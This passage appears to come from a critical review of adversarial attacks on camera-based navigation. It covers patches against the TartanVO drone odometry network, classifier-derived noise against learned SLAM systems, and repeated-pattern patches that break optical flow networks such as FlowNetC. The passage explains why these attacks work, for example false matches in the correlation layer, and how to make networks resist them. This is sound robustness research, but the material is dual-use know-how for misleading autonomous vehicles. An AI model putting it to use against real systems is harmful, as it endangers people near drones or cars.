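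There may be a threshold between the two smaller sizes, but three measurements are too few to locate it. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) presents a search for such thresholds in tests of mapping systems. Its "adversarial" conditions are fog, rain and camera faults rather than optimised patterns. The search repeatedly halves the range between a severity at which a system passes and one at which it fails. For one system at night in fog, a 3-metre change in visibility raised the trajectory error about 93-fold, which tests at a few fixed levels would have missed. The same search could help locate a threshold in patch size.

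The simulated per-trajectory results cover only the largest square, so the table cannot show whether shrinking weakens a universal patch more than a per-trajectory one. If a small patch is weak even on the flight it was optimised for, the retained share may stay near 46 per cent. If small patches still work well on single flights but are too small to work on 80 flights at once, the share will fall. A per-trajectory run at each size would show which is the case.

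### When the drone steers by the estimate

In the tests so far, the drone follows a fixed path and the patch affects only the estimate of that path. A drone that navigates by odometry acts on the estimate, so an error changes where it flies and what its camera records next. Nemcovsky and colleagues tested this by connecting TartanVO to a simple path follower in the simulation. At each step, the follower uses the estimated position to compute a motion towards the target. The simulated drone makes that motion, and the software renders the view from its new position. If the estimate drifts left of the planned line, the follower steers right, which brings the estimated position back to the line but moves the drone itself off it.

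They made ten such flights of 45 metres, one from each starting position to a random target near the patch. The best universal patch caused a deviation of 71 per cent, or about 32 metres. That was only 1.12 times the clean deviation, which must therefore have been about 63 per cent, or 28 metres.

Nemcovsky and colleagues attribute the small ratio to the large clean error, which left less for the patch to add. But the patch added about 3.4 metres over the 45-metre flights, almost the same as the 3.5 metres that universal patches added over 10 metres on unseen starting positions. The added error did not grow over the longer flights, while the clean error rose from less than 3 metres to 28.

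That rise probably had several causes. Rotation errors accumulate faster than the distance travelled, and the follower acts on positions that are already wrong. The blank square also becomes a greater problem as the drone approaches it. When an 80-degree camera points at the centre of a 30-metre square, the square fills the height of the image from about 25 metres away and the width from about 18. If the drone stays near its planned path, there is little in view except the patch for the last 13 metres or so, and in the clean flights the patch is an almost featureless surface.

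The nearby views may also have limited the attack. The optimisation used flights that went from about 50 to about 40 metres from the wall, whereas most of a closed-loop flight takes place closer. Nemcovsky and colleagues point out that the patches remained effective on longer trajectories without further optimisation. The averages support this only weakly. If the deviation varied by 20 points from flight to flight, the average of ten flights would have a standard error of about 6 points, close to the 8 points that the patch added. Using the same starting positions and targets for the clean and attacked flights reduces this uncertainty by an unknown amount, and choosing the best of four versions makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is.

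Nemcovsky and colleagues conclude that such patches could push an autonomous system onto a collision course. The closed-loop test gives this only weak support. Even without the attack, the drone misjudged its position by 28 metres after flying 45, which is too inaccurate for safe navigation, so we cannot tell from this test whether a patch can make a working system fail. Testing that would require a system whose error without the attack stays small over the whole flight, for example one that also uses other sensors or corrects its earlier estimates.

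The retained share can't be calculated for closed-loop flight because the study has no per-trajectory patches for comparison. Such patches would be difficult to compute because changing the patch changes the flight path, so the images prepared in advance would no longer match what the camera records.

### Recorded flights with a computed patch

To test the patch on real images, Nemcovsky and colleagues flew a DJI Tello, a small consumer drone, in an indoor arena where a motion-capture system recorded its true movement. They made 48 recordings of 45 frames each. The flights averaged 1.56 metres in length and started 7.2 metres from the plane of the patch. The patch measured 1.92 by 1.24 metres and covered 8.8 per cent of the image on average, much less than the square in the simulation did.

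The deviation was 34 per cent with per-trajectory patches (2.31 times the clean deviation), 22 per cent with a universal patch on known flights (1.50 times) and 19 per cent with a universal patch on unseen flights (1.28 times). The clean deviation was therefore about 15 per cent.

| | Simulated flights | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Clean deviation | 26% | 15% |
| Per-trajectory patches | 103% | 34% |
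| Universal patch, known flights | 80% | 22% |
| Universal patches, unseen starting positions | 61% | 19% |
| Retained share, known flights | 70% | 38% |
| Retained share, unseen starting positions | 46% | 22% |

These effects are small in absolute terms. On an average recording, the clean estimate ends about 23 cm from the true position. A patch made for that recording adds 30 cm, and a universal patch optimised on other recordings adds about 7 cm.

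Nemcovsky and colleagues attribute the weaker effect partly to the smaller patch and expect a larger one to cause larger deviations. The simulated results support that expectation. But patch size may not explain why the patch retained a smaller share of its added error on the real recordings. Most of the difference between the two datasets appears when one patch is shared among known flights, which removed 30 per cent of the added error in simulation and 62 per cent on the recordings. Moving to unseen flights then removed roughly a third of the remainder in simulation and somewhat over two fifths on the recordings.

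One possible explanation is that a small patch has too few pixels to suit many flights at once. The real flights also varied more in direction. Simulated flights from the same position differed only by a gentle turn, whereas the real drone flew towards targets spread across the plane of the patch. A third possibility is that each per-trajectory patch was fitted partly to the noise and errors in its own recording, which can't be done with a universal patch. Real frames contain sensor noise, and the software locates the patch area from printed markers with small errors that change from frame to frame. Fitting to these would raise the per-trajectory figure and lower the retained share without making the universal patch any weaker. Optimising a patch on one recording and testing it on another of nearly the same flight would measure this effect.

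Nemcovsky and colleagues used software to draw every pattern into the recorded frames. Their sample frames show an original image followed by one with the pattern projected onto it. They had to insert the clean, random, universal and per-trajectory patches into the same recording to test them on exactly the same flight. Some of the study's wording suggests that the drone flew past a printed pattern, because the main text places the patch on a flat screen and the supplement refers to a printed patch.

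The real-data result therefore does not cover how printing, lamp reflections or changes in camera exposure alter a pattern. Ding and colleagues did test printed patterns, limiting the colours during optimisation to those a printer can reproduce. Their discs still misled pose networks in photographs, though at distances of 20 to 50 cm on a table. Nemcovsky and colleagues also discarded recordings with incomplete camera poses or patch positions, so the 48 flights are those in which the software could track the patch area reliably.

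### How far "unseen" goes

Nemcovsky and colleagues say that their universal attacks generalise to out-of-sample data. In the simulation, the split by starting position implies that this holds only for viewpoints a few metres away. The real recordings cover a similarly narrow range, since all the flights began within 8.5 degrees to either side of the patch, a sideways spread of about 2 metres at a distance of 7.2 metres. A universal patch that loses more than half of the per-trajectory effect over such small changes might lose much more in a different street or under different lighting.

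Every test used TartanVO, the network that the patches were optimised against. Nemcovsky and colleagues mention in their introduction that adversarial perturbations often transfer between models, but they did not test this. The patch also stayed in one place, and they suggest that choosing its location could make the attack stronger. Nemcovsky's later work, *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information*, presents a general method for optimising the positions and contents of several patches together. A better location might increase the damage on known flights without making a patch less dependent on the scene.

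The most useful missing test is to try each per-trajectory patch on other flights. Nemcovsky and colleagues tried each one only on its own flight, so the benefit of optimising on many flights is unknown. If a patch made for one flight caused an average deviation of 55 per cent on flights from other starting positions, universal patches, at 61 per cent, would be only slightly better. The main finding would then be that almost any optimised patch works from nearby viewpoints. If the average were 30 per cent, barely above the clean error, optimising on many flights would be essential.

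The universal result on known flights sets a rough upper limit on the average effect of a per-trajectory patch across all 100 flights, because each of those patches was also a possible choice for the universal attack. If the search for the universal patch had been perfect and had directly maximised the reported deviation, no per-trajectory patch could average more than 80 per cent. The limit is only approximate for the actual search, and it leaves a wide range of averages possible. Testing all 100 patches on all 100 flights would measure these averages directly, with 10,000 evaluations and no further optimisation. It would also show how the effect declines with distance, since some pairs of flights share a starting position and others start on opposite sides of the ring.

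### Later tests on other networks

No one seems to have published a replication of the experiment on a newer odometry network. A shorter workshop version by Nemcovsky and colleagues reports the same figures from the same data, so it adds no independent evidence. Later attacks have mostly had different targets. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori report serious deviations in simulation, but their patch is a display whose content moves in a fixed direction, not a fixed print, and their target is odometry based on matching distinctive image features. *Adversary is on the Road*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* target systems that also build a map.

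Researchers have tested newer learned systems for robustness, but with other disturbances. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) uses corrupted images to test the released weights of DPVO, a learned odometry network, and DROID-SLAM, which adjusts its estimates over many frames together. (DPVO is called "patch-based" because it tracks small pieces of the image, not because of adversarial patches.) Such tests can show how a system handles poor images, but they cannot replace an optimised attack. In the wall experiment, for example, random patches did TartanVO no harm, while an optimised patch of the same size tripled its error.

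The closest later evidence comes from Ding and colleagues' printed discs, although their task is to locate a few cameras around an object rather than to follow one moving camera. Their optimised disc is a universal perturbation. At each optimisation step, they randomly chose one of 32 objects and one of six environments, rendered two views, and changed the slice so that DUSt3R would assign both cameras the same orientation. They then photographed the printed disc with 24 real objects and tested six networks, five of which they had not used in the optimisation.

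With DUSt3R, the pattern cut the share of camera pairs with a rotation error below 15 degrees from 100 per cent on the ordinary tabletop to zero. With the five other networks, the share fell from 57–99 per cent to 6–20 per cent. One fixed pattern can therefore disrupt several newer pose networks, even with objects it was not optimised on.

But much of this effect comes from the disc's symmetry. For PoseDiffusion, one of the five other networks, the proportion was 64 per cent on the ordinary tabletop, 19 per cent on the unoptimised disc and 14 per cent on the optimised one. Optimisation contributed only 5 of the 50 points lost. For MASt3R, which like DUSt3R predicts 3D positions for pixels, it contributed 39 of the 93 points lost. Ding and colleagues did not optimise a separate disc for each object or set of views, so a retained share cannot be calculated from their results to compare with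 the 46 per cent from the simulated flights.

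## Per-image perturbations carried to other pose networks and to a mapping system

Nemcovsky and colleagues tried their universal patches on new flights, but only on TartanVO. Two other studies applied per-image perturbations to other networks, but used each perturbation only on the image or frame pair it came from.

Suppose an attacker computes a perturbation $\delta_i$ from network $f$ and input $x_i$. The error $\ell(g(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)$ on another network $g$ measures transfer across networks, and the error $\ell(f(x_j+\delta_i),y_j)$ on another input $x_j$ measures generalisation across trajectories. Either error can be large while the other is small. A pattern that exploits a peculiarity of TartanVO's matching stage might work on every flight past the wall but have no effect on a second network. Noise along the window frames in one photograph might increase the error of every network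 that relies on those edges, but have no effect once the camera has moved and the edges fall on other pixels.

### Attacking one frame pair at a time

Chawla, Varma and colleagues (2022) attacked SC-Depth, which trains a pose network and a depth network together on unlabelled video, in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation*. The networks are trained to reduce the difference between a real frame and a reconstruction made from a neighbouring frame using the estimated depth and camera motion. The researchers tested the attacks on KITTI driving sequences 09 and 10, which have 1,591 and 1,201 images.

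They ran PGD on each frame pair separately, changing pixel values by one level per iteration and by at most $\varepsilon$ levels out of 255 in total. At $\varepsilon=4$ they used five iterations, only one more than a pixel needs to reach the limit, so a longer search might have found stronger perturbations. Each image in a pair has its own perturbation, so a frame in the middle of a drive, which belongs to two pairs, has two altered versions.

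Chawla and colleagues increased the networks' training loss in the untargeted attack and steered the estimate towards a particular wrong motion in the targeted attacks. The table gives the average error of a single step as a multiple of the clean error, for sequences 09 and 10 in that order.

| Attack | $\varepsilon$ | Translation error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 16 | 2.50 / 3.19 | 3.11 / 3.29 |
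| Turn in the opposite direction | 4 | 4.83 / 5.75 | 18.46 / 17.83 |
| Movement backwards | 4 | 2.16 / 2.30 | 3.65 / 3.16 |
| Whole motion reversed | 4 | 1.51 / 3.07 | 8.35 / 7.75 |

The attack on the turn caused five to six times as much rotation error as the untargeted attack, with a quarter of the allowed change. The untargeted attack is probably weak because a perturbation can increase the reconstruction error by spoiling the depth estimate while barely changing the estimated camera motion. Using it as the per-input reference would greatly overstate how much of the per-input attack's effect a universal perturbation retains.

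Reversing the whole motion caused less than half as much rotation error as reversing the turn alone. The perturbation also had to change the translation within the same bound. These are single-step errors, so they are not comparable with the fourfold rise in final deviation that the per-trajectory wall patches caused.

### The effect on other pose networks

Chawla and colleagues then tested the images perturbed for SC-Depth at $\varepsilon=4$ on two other pose networks. G2S has a similar convolutional design but was trained with a different loss, which uses GPS data to set the scale. MT-SfMLearner is a transformer, a heavier type of network. The untargeted perturbations did not transfer to either network. The targeted ones increased the drift of the estimated paths but, unlike on SC-Depth, did not drastically change their shape.

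The perturbations therefore lost much of their effect, but the loss can't be measured because Chawla and colleagues show the result only as plotted paths. A plotted path also doesn't reliably show the average error per step, since a single early rotation error rotates the rest of the path.

Even so, the comparison between the two kinds of attack suggests that the targeted perturbations did not disturb G2S and MT-SfMLearner merely by adding noise. The untargeted perturbations had the same size limit, so they should have disturbed those networks too if any noise of that size could. A test within SC-Depth supports this, as perturbations optimised against either the depth or the pose network raised the other's errors by at most 4 per cent. The two networks had learned together from the same video but shared almost no weakness, whereas pose networks of different designs shared some. Having the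 same task may matter more for transfer than having the same training data, though three pose networks are too few to settle it.

Chawla and colleagues did not apply the perturbation from one frame pair to another pair, so their results do not show whether it would work on other stretches of road, even for SC-Depth.

### What a mapping system adds to odometry

Unlike SC-Depth and TartanVO, a SLAM system builds a map and uses it to correct earlier estimates. *ORB-SLAM2* (Mur-Artal and Tardós, 2016) is a widely used example. It finds distinctive points, called keypoints, in each image and gives each point a short binary code for recognising it later. It stores selected frames as keyframes and the points visible in them as a 3D map.

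To locate a new frame, the system matches its keypoints $x_i$ to map points $X_i$ and looks for the rotation $R$ and translation $t$ that fit the matches best. Apart from a weighting for image scale, it solves

$$\{R,t\}=\arg\min_{R,t}\sum_i\rho\!\left(\left\|x_i-\pi(RX_i+t)\right\|^2\right),$$

where $\pi$ projects a 3D point into the image. The function $\rho$ is the Huber cost, which treats small errors quadratically and large ones linearly. With a threshold of one pixel, a match that is ten pixels off costs 9.5 units instead of 50. A few wrong matches then have little influence, but many wrong matches that agree with one another can still move the estimate.

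Other steps revise what the system has already estimated. Bundle adjustment jointly shifts keyframes and map points to best fit the observations. When the system recognises a place it mapped earlier, loop closure aligns the two visits and spreads the accumulated discrepancy over the keyframes between them. If tracking fails, the system can relocalise by searching the map for the current view and resuming from there.

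Loop closure normally reduces errors, but a false match can add them. Suppose 100 equally reliable steps around a block end 2 metres from the starting point. The least-squares correction changes each step by 2 cm. If the system wrongly matches two places 50 metres apart, the same calculation changes each step by 50 cm, including the accurate ones.

On clean images, the full system is much more accurate than frame-to-frame tracking. Tang, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *GCNv2*, report a trajectory error of 15.1 cm for ORB keypoints tracked from frame to frame on a recording of a desk, and 1.6 cm for the complete ORB-SLAM2. (The frame-to-frame test covered 200 frames, so the two figures may not refer to the same stretch.)

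### Noise from a classifier

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (May 2025), Gkeka, Sun and colleagues attacked GCN-SLAM, Tang and colleagues' system, which replaces ORB-SLAM2's keypoint extraction with a neural network, GCNv2, and keeps the loop closure and global optimisation. They targeted GCNv2 but took the gradients from InceptionResNetV2, an image classifier. The main attack takes a single step, $\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x J$, where $J$ is the classifier's loss. PGD gave similar results.

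The perturbation sizes ranged from 0.005 to 0.30. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.05 is about 13 levels out of 255 and 0.30 is about 77, far more than Chawla and colleagues allowed. The test data were five indoor recordings from the TUM dataset, made with a camera that also measures depth. Each cell below gives the average trajectory error in metres, followed by the share of frames for which the system found no pose.

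| Recording | Clean | $\varepsilon=0.005$ | $\varepsilon=0.05$ | $\varepsilon=0.10$ | $\varepsilon=0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fr1_360 | 0.21 / 0% | 0.26 / 0% | 0.30 / 76% | 0.39 / 76% | 0.72 / 77% |
| fr1_floor | 0.33 / 14% | 0.33 / 14% | 0.35 / 15% | 0.47 / 27% | 0.67 / 45% |
| fr1_desk | 0.02 / 0% | 0.02 / 0% | 0.03 / 0% | 0.04 / 0% | 0.14 / 0% |
| fr1_desk2 | 0.04 / 0% | 0.04 / 0% | 0.06 / 0% | 0.07 / 1% | 0.97 / 96% |
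| fr1_room | 0.16 / 0% | 0.21 / 0% | 0.52 / 0% | 0.63 / 39% | 0.67 / 39% |

The trajectory error is hard to interpret without the number of lost frames, because Gkeka and colleagues reuse the last pose found for any frame without one. The error therefore partly reflects how far the camera moved after tracking stopped. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the system lost three quarters of the frames in fr1_360, but the average error rose by only 9 cm. On fr1_room, perturbations of the same size more than tripled the error without causing any lost frames. A wrong position may be more dangerous for a robot than a missing one, because the robot can stop when its system reports no position.

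It is less certain that the classifier's gradients caused the damage. Gkeka and colleagues report no control test with random noise of the same size, whereas Nemcovsky and colleagues tested random and shuffled patches. Gkeka and colleagues did repeat the attack with gradients from two other classifiers, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet, and got very similar results. They treat this as evidence of transfer, but the results would also be similar if almost any fine-grained noise of that strength disrupted the keypoints. They also did not attack GCNv2 with its own gradients, so there is no direct attack to compare with when judging how much of the effect transferred.

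The same noise also disrupted DXSLAM, a second system with learned keypoints. According to *DXSLAM* (2020), the system has its own methods for relocalisation and loop closure. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, its share of lost frames rose from 9 to 96 per cent on fr1_360 and from 13 to 36 per cent on fr1_floor. The other recordings are poor tests because DXSLAM already lost more than half of their frames without an attack. On one of them, fr1_room, noise of the same size reduced the share of lost frames from 52 to 16 per cent.

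Such reversals suggest that chance plays a large part. When Gkeka and colleagues perturbed only the areas around detected objects, GCN-SLAM lost 92 per cent of fr1_desk2 at the smallest perturbation size and nothing at the next two. ORB-SLAM2 runs several processes in parallel and can give different results on the same recording, which is why Mur-Artal and Tardós report the median of five runs. Gkeka and colleagues give only one figure per setting. Tracking can also fail abruptly. Hefny and colleagues found that ORB keypoints lasted about as long in simulated rain of 50 mm an hour as in clear weather, then failed completely at 200 mm. Near such a limit, a small random difference could determine whether a system loses almost everything or nothing.

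### Absorbing errors and spreading them

The 2025 results do not show how much the mapping steps reduced the error. Measuring this would require running GCNv2 from frame to frame on the same perturbed images with the later steps switched off. The complete system withstood strong noise on the desk recording, where it kept tracking throughout and its error stayed at 4 cm or less up to $\varepsilon=0.10$. Gkeka and colleagues attribute this to small camera movements and plenty of objects in view, which would also help frame-to-frame tracking.

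GCN-SLAM also lacks one of ORB-SLAM2's safeguards. ORB-SLAM2 first predicts where keypoints should appear by assuming that the camera moves at constant velocity, and matches against the last keyframe only if that fails. Tang and colleagues disabled the prediction to test their keypoints in isolation. ORB-SLAM2's unmodified tracking method might lose fewer frames.

Some evidence suggests that errors persist. In one test on fr1_room, Gkeka and colleagues perturbed 39 per cent of the frames, and the average error reached 0.61 metres, almost the same as with all frames perturbed. The error rose noticeably after frame 880, which they attribute mainly to earlier perturbed stretches. Neither loop closure nor bundle adjustment had removed their effect by then, but the test does not show whether those steps made it worse.

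Clearer evidence that errors spread comes from attacks on loop closure. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on robotic vehicles' sensors, includes an experiment in which added patches and objects made one location resemble another. ORB-SLAM2 found 34 matching keypoints, closed a loop that did not exist and moved its estimate to the wrong place. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) cites earlier work in which attacks caused damaging loop-closure errors. These attacks targeted place recognition, so they show that a global correction can spread an error but do not show that ordinary image noise will trigger one.

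### Reuse across images and routes

Gkeka and colleagues computed new noise for every frame, and they think this is part of why the attack works. The noise moves the keypoints to different places in successive images, which leads to false matches. In a targeted version, they steered the classifier towards a chosen wrong label. The attack was weaker when every frame was steered towards the same label than when each was steered towards a random one.

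A universal whole-image perturbation would lack this variation. It would stay at the same pixels as the scene moved, so any keypoints it created would be consistent with a stationary camera. It is unclear whether this would do more or less damage. Hefny and colleagues simulated lens faults, which also stay fixed in the image but are not optimised, and found mixed effects. Dirt on the lens left ORB-SLAM3's error on a KITTI drive almost unchanged at 13 cm, while a severe crack raised its error on an indoor recording from 1 to 17 cm.

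Studies of patch attacks on systems with hand-designed keypoints do not fill the gap either. The abstract of Zhang and Mori's 2025 study of moving patches mentions simulated tests but no reuse on a second route. Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on camera-guided drones. They showed the same moving patterns to a fixed camera at six distances, in simulation and with a real projector, but their simulated drone had only one planned route, straight towards the screen.

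Chen and colleagues (2024) come closest to separating the two properties. They generated their patches without using the internals of any SLAM system, and errors rose in all five systems they tested. But they tuned each patch to its surroundings using frames recorded there in advance, and their stated aim was a patch that stays harmless elsewhere. Untuned patches, which they tried in three of the locations, had only a slight effect.

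## One patch against many optical flow networks

In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) sought a patch that disrupts optical flow in any driving scene and at any position in the image, whereas Chen and colleagues wanted a patch for one place. Their 2019 attack was the first on optical flow networks themselves. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018) had already described an attack that follows gradients through a flow algorithm, but that attack targeted a network that classifies the actions in a video.

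### A patch for any driving scene

Ranjan and colleagues pasted a small disc into both frames at the same position, angle and size, as if it were stuck to the car's windscreen. The correct displacement inside the disc is therefore zero. They optimised it on about 32,000 frames of KITTI driving video, varying the position freely, the angle by up to 10 degrees and the size by up to 5 per cent. These frames have no measured flow, so the network's own output on the clean pair served as the reference. With $F(I)$ for that output and $F(I_p)$ for the output once patch $p$ is in both frames, the patch minimises the average cosine of the angle between the two:

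$$\hat p=\arg\min_p\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F(I)\cdot F(I_p)}{\|F(I)\|\,\|F(I_p)\|}\right].$$

The cosine is 1 when the two flows point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, so the patch is optimised to reverse the motion. The cosine does not depend on the length of the displacements, but the endpoint error that Ranjan and colleagues report does.

They optimised a separate patch for each combination of five networks and four patch sizes, then pasted it at a random position in each annotated image pair of the KITTI 2015 benchmark. The table gives the endpoint error in pixels and the share of the image each patch covers.

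| Network | No patch | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 40.27 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 24.42 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 | 21.22 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.50 | 11.86 | 12.52 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.24 | 18.73 | 18.43 |

FlowNetC and FlowNet2 are encoder-decoders, which compress the images into a small set of features and then expand them into a flow field. The other three use a pyramid, estimating the flow on a coarse version of the images and refining it on finer ones. Ranjan and colleagues concluded that the encoder-decoder design was the weakness.

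They also optimised one patch on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together and tested it on seven methods, this time moving it between frames like an object in the scene. They call this patch "universal" because it is meant for several networks, but all their patches are universal in the sense that each applies to many inputs. The patch raised FlowNetC's error to 86.12 pixels and FlowNet2's to 36.13. The error of the other five methods, including two classical ones without neural networks, changed by at most 3 per cent. PWC-Net's error stayed at 11.01 pixels, even though they had optimised the patch on it. The large effect on FlowNetC is weak evidence of transfer across networks, because FlowNet2 is a stack of smaller networks that includes a FlowNetC.

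Most of the error lies outside the patch. When Ranjan and colleagues excluded the patch area from the error calculation, FlowNetC's error in the joint test was still 80.69 pixels. They also filmed scenes containing a printed copy of the patch and saw FlowNetC's output break down whether or not the camera moved, but they give no error figures for the video.

The test images may not be fully separate from the 32,000 frames used to optimise the patch. Ranjan and colleagues took the camera motion for the test images from the same raw recordings as those frames, and they do not say whether they removed the test scenes first. A small disc can hardly have adapted to single images among so many, though. More importantly, they optimised no patch for an individual frame pair, so the share of such a patch's effect that the universal patch retains can't be calculated.

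### False matches in the correlation layer

Part of the reported damage came from scaling the input images incorrectly. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, noticed that Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the inputs to FlowNetC and FlowNet2 differently from how the networks' developers had scaled them in training. With the right scaling, FlowNetC's clean error fell from 14.52 to 11.50 pixels, and its error with a patch covering 2.1 per cent of the image fell from 94.51 to 52.66. FlowNet2's error under attack fell from 27.59 to 12.40, little more than its clean error of 10.07.

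Schrodi and colleagues tried a grid of patch positions in each image and reported the error at the worst one, so these attacked errors are not comparable with those in the first study, which placed the patch at random. At a random position and with the right scaling, a patch of this size raised FlowNetC's error by about 14 pixels, to 25.95. Ranjan and colleagues had measured an increase of 68 pixels.

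The encoder-decoder explanation also failed. FlowNetS is an encoder-decoder with no pyramid, yet an optimised patch at the worst position raised its error only from 14.33 to 17.35 pixels. The main difference from FlowNetC is that FlowNetS has no correlation layer. In FlowNetC, this layer takes features $f_1(x)$ from each position in the first frame and compares them with the features at many displacements $d$ in the second:

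$$c(x,d)=f_1(x)\cdot f_2(x+d).$$

On distinctive texture, the score peaks at the true displacement, and later layers convert that peak into a motion estimate.

Schrodi and colleagues traced the patch's damage in FlowNetC to the correlation scores. They ran the network on images with a disc of random noise and stored the output of each component. They then put the adversarial patch in the same place and replaced one component's output at a time with the stored version. Replacing the correlation scores reduced the error from 25.95 to 12.67 pixels, which removed 92 per cent of what the patch had added. Replacing the output of a branch that bypasses the correlation layer instead raised the error to 28.36 pixels.

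The optimised patches contain many repeated motifs, and repetition is a known difficulty in matching. Suppose that a pattern repeats every $p$ pixels and that the features at $x$ depend only on pixels inside the patch. Shifting by one period then gives identical features, so

$$c(x,0)=c(x,p)=c(x,2p)=\dots$$

for all shifts that stay well inside the patch. The correct match, at zero displacement, scores no higher than the false ones. This is a form of the aperture problem: someone watching a striped awning through a small hole cannot tell whether it has moved by one stripe, by two or not at all. Later layers in FlowNetC then spread the ambiguous signal over the surrounding image.

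By this argument, the patch produces the same false matches whatever street, cars or light surround it, which explains how a single pattern can work on thousands of scenes.

### Stripes drawn by hand

If repetition is the cause, a suitable repeating pattern should work without optimisation. Schrodi and colleagues drew a disc of thin black and white vertical stripes and tested it on seven networks. The table gives endpoint errors in pixels for discs covering 2.1 per cent of the image. The median column is for a typical disc position, and the other columns are for the worst position.

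| Network | No patch | Optimised, worst position | Stripes, median position | Stripes, worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 52.66 | 23.41 | 46.12 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 9.95 | 12.16 | 9.60 | 13.08 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 17.35 | 14.64 | 20.10 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.40 | 12.08 | 21.63 |
| SpyNet | 24.26 | 27.47 | 23.28 | 27.46 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 18.08 | 12.02 | 16.87 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 8.48 | 5.49 | 8.69 |

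(Some medians are lower than the clean error because the true flow inside the disc counts as zero, and most networks estimate that correctly.)

On FlowNetC, the stripes added 84 per cent as much error as the optimised patch at the worst position. The stripes were designed without any images, so they cannot have been fitted to particular scenes. Their effect is therefore stronger evidence for the matching explanation than the success of a patch fitted to 32,000 frames.

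On four of the networks, the stripes did more damage than the optimised patch, most clearly on FlowNet2. The optimisation could have produced stripes, so it must have missed stronger patterns. This may be partly because it minimised the cosine at random positions rather than maximising the endpoint error at the worst one. Stripes at the worst position doubled FlowNet2's error, although Schrodi and colleagues describe FlowNetC as the only truly vulnerable network. FlowNet2 contains a FlowNetC, which fits this result.

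Thick stripes, low contrast and diagonal stripes all weakened the effect. Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Defenses*, tried a hand-made checkerboard of about the same size, which raised FlowNetC's error only from 15.42 to 16.21 pixels. A checkerboard varies most strongly along its diagonals, so this may be the same weakness that Schrodi and colleagues found in diagonal stripes.

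### Giving each feature a wider view

The scores are equal only if the features depend only on the patch. Before FlowNetC's correlation layer, each feature depends on a 31 by 31 pixel square of the image, called its receptive field. A disc 102 pixels across can contain many such squares, but one 25 pixels across is too small to contain any. Stripes of that size left the error at a typical position almost unchanged, at 11.66 pixels.

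Schrodi and colleagues therefore built Robust FlowNetC, which has more layers before the correlation and a receptive field of 103 pixels. Stripes at the worst position raised its error by 3 pixels, compared with 35 for the original. They also trained it with a newer procedure, which could account for some of the improvement. But across further variants they built, with receptive fields from 19 to 103 pixels, the worst-case error mostly fell as the field grew.

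The opposite change made RAFT, a resistant network, more vulnerable. RAFT compares all positions in one frame with all positions in the other, and its receptive field before that step is 106 pixels. A separate context encoder passes on features of the first frame without any matching. Replacing RAFT's encoder with FlowNetC's, which has a narrower receptive field, raised its error under stripes at the worst position from 8.69 to 10.50 pixels. Removing only the context encoder raised it to 10.09, and making both changes raised it to 19.12. The narrow field alone did little harm, probably because the context features still helped RAFT resolve the ambiguity.

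The tests don't show what a larger patch would do to the wider networks. A 103-pixel square has a diagonal of about 146 pixels, so it barely fits inside the largest disc tested, which was 153 pixels across. Almost no features in Robust FlowNetC depended on stripes alone.

### Pattern and position

Searching for the worst position in every image makes an attack partly per-input, even if the pattern never changes. On FlowNetC, stripes added 11.9 pixels of error at a typical position, 34 per cent of the 34.6 they added at the worst position. On RAFT, stripes at a typical position added no error, so all the damage depended on choosing the position for each image. Schrodi and colleagues found that areas with fast motion were often the most sensitive, and consider such placement hard to exploit physically.

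The ambiguity that the stripes create also occurs in ordinary footage. *Multiple Hypothesis Flow Estimation for Video Frame Interpolation under Matching Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of a turning windmill, whose identical blades allow several valid matches. Methods that estimate only one match per pixel can distort the blades when they use the flow to generate an intermediate frame. The paper proposes keeping several candidate flows and selecting the most reliable one at each pixel.

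The wall patches succeeded against TartanVO even though it uses PWC-Net, one of the resistant networks, as its matching stage. But those patches took up far more of the image than the ones tested here, and the motion was much smaller. A patch covering 2.1 per cent of the image added 0.8 pixels to PWC-Net's error on driving scenes, which is small next to a clean error of 11 pixels. On the simulated drone flights, an extra 0.8 pixels of error would have exceeded the true displacement at the edge of the patch. A flow network can therefore look robust on a driving benchmark and still be a weak basis for odometry.

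### Evidence on newer networks

Scheurer and colleagues tested the attack on more recent networks, placing circular patches 100 pixels across on KITTI images. They averaged the results over four separately optimised patches.

| Network | No patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 84.48 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 11.10 | 12.64 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| GMA | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 | 0.78 |

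This independently confirms that Robust FlowNetC resists the patch. The absolute errors need careful interpretation. FlowNetC's clean error is closer to the one Ranjan and colleagues measured than to the corrected 11.50, so the old scaling mistake may be present here too. RAFT's clean error is about a ninth of what Schrodi and colleagues found, which suggests that this version was trained on KITTI itself and may be unusually reliable on these images.

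Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the accurate networks are robust because they recognise the patch as a static object and correctly give it zero motion. A weak search probably doesn't explain RAFT's robustness, since attacks with ten combinations of optimiser settings changed its output by only 0.2 to 0.4 pixels on average. The same ten combinations changed FlowNetC's output by between 8 and 76 pixels, so testing only the least effective one would have greatly underestimated its vulnerability.

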